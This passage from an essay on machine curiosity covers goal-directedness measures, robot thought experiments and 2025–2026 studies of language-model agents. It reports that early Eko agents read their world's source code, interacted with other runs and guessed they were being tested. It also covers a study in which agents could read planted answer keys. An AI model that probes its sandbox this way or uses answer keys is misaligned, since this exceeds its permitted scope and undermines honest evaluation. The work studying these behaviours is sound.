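If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has been able to learn about the change should choose left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way. A mouse that ran right out of habit would keep running right after either change.

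By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also say that a trained policy whose weights no longer change is generally not an agent, although the training process is. This makes the definition awkward to apply to a robot in a flat, far from the process that created it. Fixed weights also don't always prevent adaptation, since the networks that Duan and colleagues trained could use their memory to adapt to new levers.

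Suppose someone swapped the wires to the robots' wheels, so that left became right. Robot B would adapt if it could correct its model, and Robot C would adapt through training, but Robot A would keep following the same rules. Kenton and colleagues' test can therefore distinguish A from the other two, but not curiosity from a cleaning goal. To tell those apart, we have to change what an action teaches the robot. For example, we could arrange for nudging the chime to reveal nothing new, then see whether C still nudges it.

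MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure goals by degree. For a given goal, they model agents of every level of competence, and assume that each behaves as randomly as it can while still achieving that level. They choose the model that best predicts the system's actions and compare it with a random guess:

goal-directedness = average of [ln P(action | best model) − ln(1 / number of options)]

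Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives this choice a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements are just as predictable from the cheese's position.

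The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. If they allow goals that concern only a system's own actions, any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score. This is the problem of inventing an objective after seeing the behaviour. If they leave out the outcome the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. To measure C's curiosity, they would have to include how well C predicts its surroundings as one of the outcomes.

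Even then, a high score would not show that C seeks knowledge for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. Suppose a robot could affect the floor's cleanliness only through what it learned about dust. It would score at least as high for learning about dust as for cleaning, even if it sought knowledge only to help it clean.

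### Five requirements for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues ask directly about curiosity in language-model agents. They suggest behavioural tests for the first four of their requirements; the fifth concerns only open-ended curiosity. These tests are useful when nobody can tell from a system's design how it works.

| Requirement | What does not count | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how the environment responds | Measuring how unusual the model's own text is | The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and researchers compare the prediction with what happens |
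| Improve the predictions through interaction | Knowledge from earlier training or a fixed library | After some observations, the agent predicts new cases better, and improves more than an agent that did not make the observations |
| Act in order to learn | Choosing actions only for their task reward | Among actions about equally useful for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, but not after researchers remove its intrinsic signal |
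| Retain the improvement | Learning that exists only in the current context | Predictions stay accurate if researchers clear the context but keep the agent's lasting memory, and get worse if they clear both |
| Choose what to investigate | A question or problem that people supplied | None proposed |

Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current language-model agents explore randomly rather than out of curiosity. Raising a language model's temperature setting makes unlikely words more common in its output. Other methods generate many answers and keep the best, or search through alternative lines of reasoning. These methods produce more varied output but don't change the function that turns context into probabilities.

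Saving useful material isn't enough to make a program curious either. The Minecraft agent Voyager stores programs that have worked and reuses them. Amayuelas and colleagues don't count this as curiosity, because nothing in Voyager scores its predictions about the game or selects actions that should improve them. They are more positive about SENSEI, which trains a model of its environment and explores where that model is uncertain, though its designers fixed in advance what it should treat as interesting.

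One objection to their conclusion is that a language model learns within its context. As an agent reads the results of its actions, its predictions can become more accurate even though its weights don't change. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this could satisfy the first two requirements, but they reply that learning in context does not by itself make the agent choose actions for what it would learn from them. They add that the agent loses what it has learned when the observations drop out of the context.

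The first part of the reply is the stronger one. It rightly separates learning while acting from acting in order to learn, but it doesn't show that a model with fixed weights can only do the former. The network that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained had fixed weights during testing, and it still gave up reward to pull a lever that revealed which one was best. The information was probably a means to more reward, but the network did choose an action to get it. A large language model might have learned to do something similar in training. Amayuelas and colleagues allow for this when they say that, if we can't identify the relevant parts of a system, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it. Their general conclusion about current agents goes further, but it rests on the published designs of particular systems, and they don't report trying their behavioural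 tests on any agent.

The second part depends on accepting their fourth requirement. Someone with severe amnesia may badly want to know what is in a box, even if they will forget the answer within an hour. Lasting memory makes curiosity more useful, but curiosity may not require it. Amayuelas and colleagues propose their criterion as a way for researchers to use the word. An agent could fail it and still seek information for its own sake within a single conversation.

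### Four trials for the robots

We can use how our three robots work to predict what they should do in four thought experiments. Robot C is rewarded for learning progress, and its training works as its programmer intended.

| Trial | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed box | Touches it only by chance | Avoids it | Nudges it often, then less and less |
| Screen of static | Does not react | Does not react | Watches for a while, then leaves |
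| Costly information with no use | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays if it expects to learn enough |
| No intrinsic reward | Has none to lose | Has none to lose | Gradually loses interest in the box but keeps cleaning |

The owner puts a sealed box with a clear lid in a clean corner. When the robot nudges the box, a ball inside rolls along a track in a direction that depends on where the robot touched the box. Robot B's model must include the fact that the box contains no dirt. Otherwise, B may inspect the box for the same reason it inspected the cupboard. The owner should also put out a second box with its ball glued down, and swap the boxes between runs.

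If a robot goes to the working box more often than to the other one, chance and a liking for boxes are poor explanations. If the robot needs nothing from the box, its cleaning goal is a poor explanation too. But a script could produce the same behaviour with the rule "nudge any object with moving parts twenty times, then ignore it". To test for such a script, the owner could use one box with a simple track and another with a complicated one. C should stop nudging each box when its predictions stop improving, so the number of nudges should differ, whereas a robot following the script would nudge each box twenty times.

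**The screen of static.** A robot that seeks prediction errors may never leave the screen, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. C should leave because it stops getting better at predicting the static. If the robot leaves, and has also shown interest in something it can learn, it is not simply attracted to whatever is unpredictable.

A script could pass the trial by ignoring all screens, so the owner could add a second screen that looks like static at first but repeats the same hundred images. C can learn that sequence if its predictor has enough memory, so it should spend longer there. A more general script might measure how often a pattern repeats, but it would need a different rule for the box. A curious robot could also fail the trial, since C may give up on a sequence that is too difficult for it, as it would on static.

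**Information that costs something and has no use.** The owner fixes the day's cleaning route, so nothing the robots discover can change it. Several shutters along the route hide small machines that the robots have never seen. Opening a shutter costs one point of the reward for clean floor. B would lose a point and gain nothing, so it should leave the shutters closed. C has opened similar shutters before and learned that they often hide something it can learn about. It should pay if

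β × expected learning progress > cost

where β is the weight its programmer gave to the intrinsic reward. If β is 0.5 and C expects a learning progress of 3, opening the shutter is worth 1.5 points to it and it should pay. If it expects only 1, it should not. By changing the price, the owner can find out how much cleaning C will give up, much as the researchers varied the size of the monkeys' drinks.

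This trial rules out information-seeking that serves only the cleaning goal, unless the robot is acting out of habit. Further training with the same charge should gradually remove the habit, as it should in a network that has learned to test levers.

A script could have the rule "spend up to one point on every shutter". To test for this, the owner could show the robots one of the machines through a window until C predicts it well. C should then stop spending points to see that machine but still spend them to see others. To do the same, the script would need to keep track of what the robot had learned through the window.

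**Removing the intrinsic reward.** The owner sets β to zero in one copy of C and leaves it unchanged in another. The changed copy may still visit the box at first, because its policy still has the weights that produced that interest. As training continues, it should visit the box less and keep cleaning, while the unchanged copy should still investigate new objects. Robots A and B have no intrinsic reward to remove. The owner could delete B's goal of a clean floor, but B would then stop both cleaning and looking into cupboards.

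This trial can show that the intrinsic reward caused the behaviour, but not what the reward measured. A programmer could write a module called "curiosity" that contains only a list of objects to visit, and removing it would also end the visits. To tell the two cases apart, the owner could leave β unchanged and stop C's predictor from learning. C would then make no progress anywhere, so its visits should taper off, while a program with a list would continue as before.

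The fourth trial also requires a part that the owner can remove, but whatever produces curiosity in a language model might be spread across many weights. Nobody can set β to zero in a monkey either. That leaves only the first three trials, which are harder to fake if the owner repeats them with new objects. A script with a rule for each object fails when the owner brings home an object its programmer didn't anticipate. To keep passing, the script would have to estimate how much the robot could still learn about unfamiliar objects and use that estimate to decide where to go. A programmer might still call it a script, but it would do the same job as C's reward for learning progress.

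## What language-model agents do without a task, or on meeting something unexpected

Nobody seems to have put a language-model agent through these four trials. But several research teams have left agents without a task, or shown them something unexpected, and recorded what they did. In one study, agents ran physics experiments nobody had requested. In another, agents read about a command that would have given them the complete answer to their task, and hardly ever tried it.

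### Ten cycles with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, running each three times for ten cycles per run. In each cycle the agent could save and search notes in a memory and message a human operator, who replied briefly. It ended the cycle with a private note to itself, which started the next cycle.

All 18 agents kept themselves busy, in three different ways.

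| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Tested hypotheses about itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

One o3 agent worked on route-finding methods based on ants' scent trails, and proposed adding a "negative" scent to mark bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea but could not run it, so it reasoned through the code and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. It decided to predict only the type of action next time.

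The Gemini agent's experiment comes closest to curiosity, because the agent made a prediction, checked it and changed its approach. But it was predicting its own next move, so it could have made the prediction come true. It had also asked the operator about its purpose and been told that it was there to investigate whatever interested it.

The prompt is the strongest rival explanation for all 18 runs. Szeider told the agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but also that each was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so exploring was close to being their task. The agents also had very little to explore, because they had no internet access and no surroundings, and the operator's replies were their only new information from outside. This might explain why they ended up writing about themselves.

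GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each followed a single pattern across their three runs, which Szeider attributes to strong tendencies from training. But three runs is a small sample, and low temperature settings (0 to 0.2) may also have kept each model's runs alike. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Grok ran at 0 and followed a different pattern in each of its three runs.

Szeider does not claim that the agents were conscious, and considers training on human writing the most plausible explanation for what they wrote. In a further test, he gave each model every agent's history, presented as the model's own, and asked it to rate its experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). Grok's average rating was 1.0 after reading its own histories and 9.3 after reading Claude Sonnet's. A model's description of its inner life can evidently depend on the text it has just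 read, so an agent's report that it feels curious is poor evidence that it does.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave 13 copies of an agent called Eko, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, identical simulated islands to explore. Each island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received a text list of every object's position, shape and colour, and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Every hour for thirty hours, the team reset the island and cleared the agent's context, but kept its notes.

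Each session began with the single word "Begin". The agents climbed the platforms, built towers and laid patterns on the ground. One spelled its name in cubes, and later used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. Another celebrated a run of fifty juggling catches, then worked out that they had happened too quickly for the cube to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

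Cloos and colleagues find four signs of play in this behaviour: rules the agents made up, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activities pursued for their own sake. They leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

Play is not always curiosity, however. Agent 12 made a figure out of cubes in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its list of past figures and choosing one that was missing, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. It was searching for novelty, but arranging the same twelve cubes as a butterfly reveals very little about the island. In its notes, the agent recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and warned against wasting time on it. It never got onto a raised platform, although the other twelve agents all recorded how to jump onto one.

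Agent 9 provides better evidence of curiosity. It tested whether a cube thrown in mid-jump would inherit the upward speed of the agent's body. Using the same low throwing speed each time, it threw a cube straight up from the ground and then while rising in a jump. The cube reached a height of 8.77 units from the ground throw and 25.62 from the jump. If the cube was inheriting the body's speed, a throw on the way down should reach a lower height than one from the ground. The agent tried this, and the cube reached 8.07 units.

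Six of the 13 agents discovered this trick during their thirty hours. The researchers had not known that their island allowed it. They had used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write the simulation from a general description, and Codex had added the rule about inherited speed without being asked. The program's rules therefore made the trick possible, but no person had written it in or intended it.

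Cloos and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything useful. They gave each agent an hour to pursue a set goal and compared the results with those of 13 fresh copies. When the goal was to get as many objects as possible onto the Spire, the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the fresh ones 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five cubes, compared with two of the fresh ones. When the goal was a single tall tower, the two groups did about equally well.

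The weights were the same in both groups, so any advantage had to come from the notes. The team confirmed this by deleting parts of the notes. One agent had recorded that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, and when the team erased every mention of this, the agent built two towers on average instead of six. Another agent's notes contained the false claim that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers when the team removed that claim.

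These results rule out the possibility that the agents merely wrote about discoveries they had not made, but they don't settle why the agents went looking. Exploring can improve an agent's later performance whether or not curiosity prompted it. The agents also had a practical reason to collect techniques, because the instructions at the top of their notes stated that the file was meant to guide future behaviour. Testing whether free exploration teaches an agent more than ordinary work would require a third group that spent the thirty hours on assigned tasks.

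Some of the most curious-looking behaviour came from early runs, before the team had sealed the agents off from the rest of the computer. Agents read the source code of their own world, or came across other runs and interacted with them. Some inferred from the names and arrangement of folders that they were part of an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. These agents had no task, but they still went beyond what their designers intended. None of Szeider's agents tried to keep running past the end of its session or asked for more capabilities, though they had access to far less.

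### How much the prompt explains

The Eko agents also had a file describing them as characters who were "naturally curious", got bored easily and loved exploring. An agent that explores after reading this may only be acting out the description.

Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents on the same model without this file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full description to five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time on their files or resting.

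The description was thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a wide range of activities. But removing it left some encouragement in place. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. The notes file also still came with instructions for recording hypotheses, the evidence for them and what would confirm or refute them, which would make any agent that followed them look a little like a scientist.

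The comparison also used a coarse measure. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that ran the agents, read their notes and listed the kinds of activity they had taken up. Such a list might look much the same even if the description made agents test unfamiliar objects twice as often.

The hourly restarts also affected how active the agents were. When the team let a session continue for several hours, the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops. The length of the session is a better explanation for this than satisfied curiosity about a small island. A restart made the agents active again, even though they kept their notes and the island was just as familiar.

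### Answers that agents leave unread

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task and put a complete solution in their working environment. They counted how often agents saw the solution and how often agents used it, and they counted reading it as use.

The team used three existing collections of test tasks. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified contains problems from real software, and AppWorld contains everyday chores, such as managing emails and calendars, in simulated apps. In the first two, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the agent had an extra command that, according to its help page, returned the complete solution to the task.

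| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the team had trained further on command-line tasks. The team did not test any Claude model or any of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, so the figures may not apply to the strongest agents of 2026.

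Engländer and colleagues conclude that these agents lack "environmental curiosity", which they define as the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. This differs from seeking information for its own sake, because the solution would have helped with the task, so Robot B would have had as much reason to open it as Robot C. An agent that ignores the solution shows little sign of curiosity and also isn't pursuing its task very efficiently.

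To check whether the agents left the solution alone out of respect for the task, the team had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote in the three turns after they saw a solution that they never used. No agent expressed suspicion of a trap, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 5% of cases. On SWE-Bench, the agents didn't mention the solution at all in over 96% of these cases.

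This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influence its choices. If training had taught a model to avoid answer keys, it might do so without saying so. gpt-oss used the file in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs when the team told it to find and run it, but this adds little support because the instruction also gave the model permission to use the file.

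Two other details are stronger evidence against restraint. The standard Terminal-Bench prompt already included an instruction to investigate every file found before going on, so an agent that followed its instructions would have opened the solution. Engländer and colleagues also put the solution in a file called "README.md", a common name for files that agents routinely open. gpt-oss used it in 37.5% of runs, against 37.1% with the original name. If the word "solution" had been putting the agent off, the new name should have made a difference.

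Inattention is therefore the better explanation on Terminal-Bench. The explanation is less clear on AppWorld, because the team did not try a more innocent label there and agents used the solution much less often. Not all agents exercise restraint, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed.

When gpt-oss was set to reason at length instead of briefly, its use of the solution rose from 11% to 37% of Terminal-Bench runs and from under 1% to 17% of SWE-Bench runs, but stayed near zero on AppWorld. Longer reasoning made the model more likely to come across the file. When it saw the solution in a Terminal-Bench run, it was also more likely to use it (46% of the time, up from 18%).

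Extra tools had the opposite effect. Engländer and colleagues ran gpt-oss on SWE-Bench in two agent programs, first with only a command line and then with a file editor as well. Adding the editor reduced use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3% in one program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in the other. The researchers suggest that an agent with a dedicated editor starts editing straight away instead of looking around.

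But the editor also increased the number of tasks the agents completed, which doesn't fit the team's broader claim that the settings that most encourage curiosity also give the best results on the original tasks. The claim does hold for the prompts they compared on Terminal-Bench. gpt-oss used the solution in 23% of runs with a basic prompt, 29% when told to explore first, and 37% when ordered to investigate every file, and its performance on the original tasks improved as well. Adding "Be curious" and a warning not to assume that the instructions described the best approach raised the 29% figure by only one percentage point.

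The team compared two differently trained versions of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld. The version trained on AppWorld's own tasks used the solution in 3.7% of runs, and the one trained on a wider range of command-line tasks used it in 6.3%. The narrowly trained version solved more tasks at the first attempt (44% against 35%) but slightly fewer when each had ten attempts, which suggests that narrow training makes an agent's attempts more alike. The comparison doesn't measure how curious the model was before either kind of training.

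### Questions to users

A chat assistant can seek information more directly by asking for it. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, collected assistants' questions from four public sets of conversations and had a language model sort them. They call a question curiosity-oriented if it is about, for example, why something happened, what else might explain it or what the user is assuming. Other questions, such as what format to use or whether to continue, only help the task proceed. Depending on the set, 17% to 28% of questions were curiosity-oriented. Human annotators agreed with the language model on that label in 92% of the cases they checked.

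People wrote the assistant's replies in one of the four sets, so the questions in those replies can't be used to judge whether a model is curious. The other three sets include models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

A more basic problem is that the categories depend on what a question invites the user to think about, not on what the model doesn't know. "What assumptions are you making?" counts as curious, although a good tutor might ask it already knowing the answer. "What topic should this be about?" does not count, even when the model needs the answer to proceed. A scripted program such as ELIZA could therefore have scored quite well. Borah and colleagues say they are describing observable behaviour, not an inner state, and that may be enough for their purpose of making assistants more useful.

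Curiosity-oriented questions were also most common in conversations about research, reasoning and study. A human adviser would ask such questions there too, so imitation is enough to explain the pattern. In the three sets with real model replies, users tended to write longer and more inquisitive messages after a curiosity-oriented question than after a comparable ordinary one. This is evidence about the users, and to learn about the model, one would have to check whether it used the answer and stopped asking once it had the answer.

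### Why the results seem to conflict

An Eko agent tested a prediction about falling throws that nobody had asked it to make, while gpt-oss read that a command would solve its task but continued without using it. These findings are compatible because the agents ran on different models and only gpt-oss had a task to finish. Another study suggests that both differences affect how agents behave.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put agents in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The agents had no task except to explore freely for up to 100 steps. The researchers measured how much each agent discovered from a list of places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should find in each world. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the list on average and GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%. Three small models with openly available weights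 covered between 22% and 31%, often because they repeated themselves or stopped early.

The team then trained two of the small models with rewards for completing tasks. Coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for one and from 22.2% to 12.6% for the other. The rewards seem to have taught these models to explore less. When Ye and colleagues added training that rewarded coverage, the models explored better and completed more tasks.

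Ye and colleagues told their agents to explore, so they measured how well an agent can explore, not whether it is inclined to. The Eko study comes closer to measuring inclination. Engländer and colleagues measured whether an agent that is busy with one thing will notice another. An agent could do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

We can't yet tell how much of the difference between the Eko agents and gpt-oss comes from the model and how much from having a task. GPT-5.5 did poorly on the island, which suggests that the model matters a great deal. To separate the two, someone would have to run Claude Opus 4.7 on AppWorld with the solution available, and gpt-oss on the island without a task.

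### Runs that would separate the explanations

When an agent explores without a task, it may be following its prompt, imitating inquisitive people, or acting out of curiosity. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

The effect of the prompt is the easiest to test. One group of agents would have no description of their character, a blank notes file, and permission to end the run at any time. A second group would be told that they were content to sit still. The prompt's wording would explain most of the behaviour if the first group soon stopped and the second sat still, but not if both kept testing unfamiliar objects.

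Telling imitation from curiosity is harder. Because an Eko agent keeps what it learns in text files, researchers could write the result of the mid-air throw into one copy's notes and leave it out of another's. A curious agent should run the experiment only if its notes lack the result. But a model imitating a curious character could produce the same pattern, since the character would also know whatever is in the notes.

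The experiment should therefore make the character's knowledge differ from the model's. Suppose the description says that Eko has never found out whether dropped objects fall, but has worked for years with a certain machine on the island. The model can predict what happens to a dropped object but has no information about the machine, which the researchers have just invented. An agent playing the character should drop things and ignore the machine, while a curious agent should ignore dropped objects and investigate the machine, losing interest as its predictions improve. The researchers could measure how well the agent predicts by asking a separate copy of it, with the same notes, to predict the result of each action beforehand.

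Before the last hour, researchers could tell the agent that they will delete its notes and that there will be no further sessions, so that new information would have no practical value. As in the trial with the shutters, they could also make the agent give up something for each test, such as a few cubes from a tower it was building.

A similar approach would show whether agents leave solutions unread out of restraint. Researchers would tell half the agents at the start that they may use anything they find. If restraint is the explanation, these agents should use a file labelled as the solution much more often than the others do, but an unlabelled one about as often. The researchers could also add a strange file that plainly has nothing to do with the task. Robot B would leave it closed, but a curious agent should sometimes open such files.

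None of this needs a large budget. Cloos and colleagues estimate that the models for all the runs in their study cost about $8,000.
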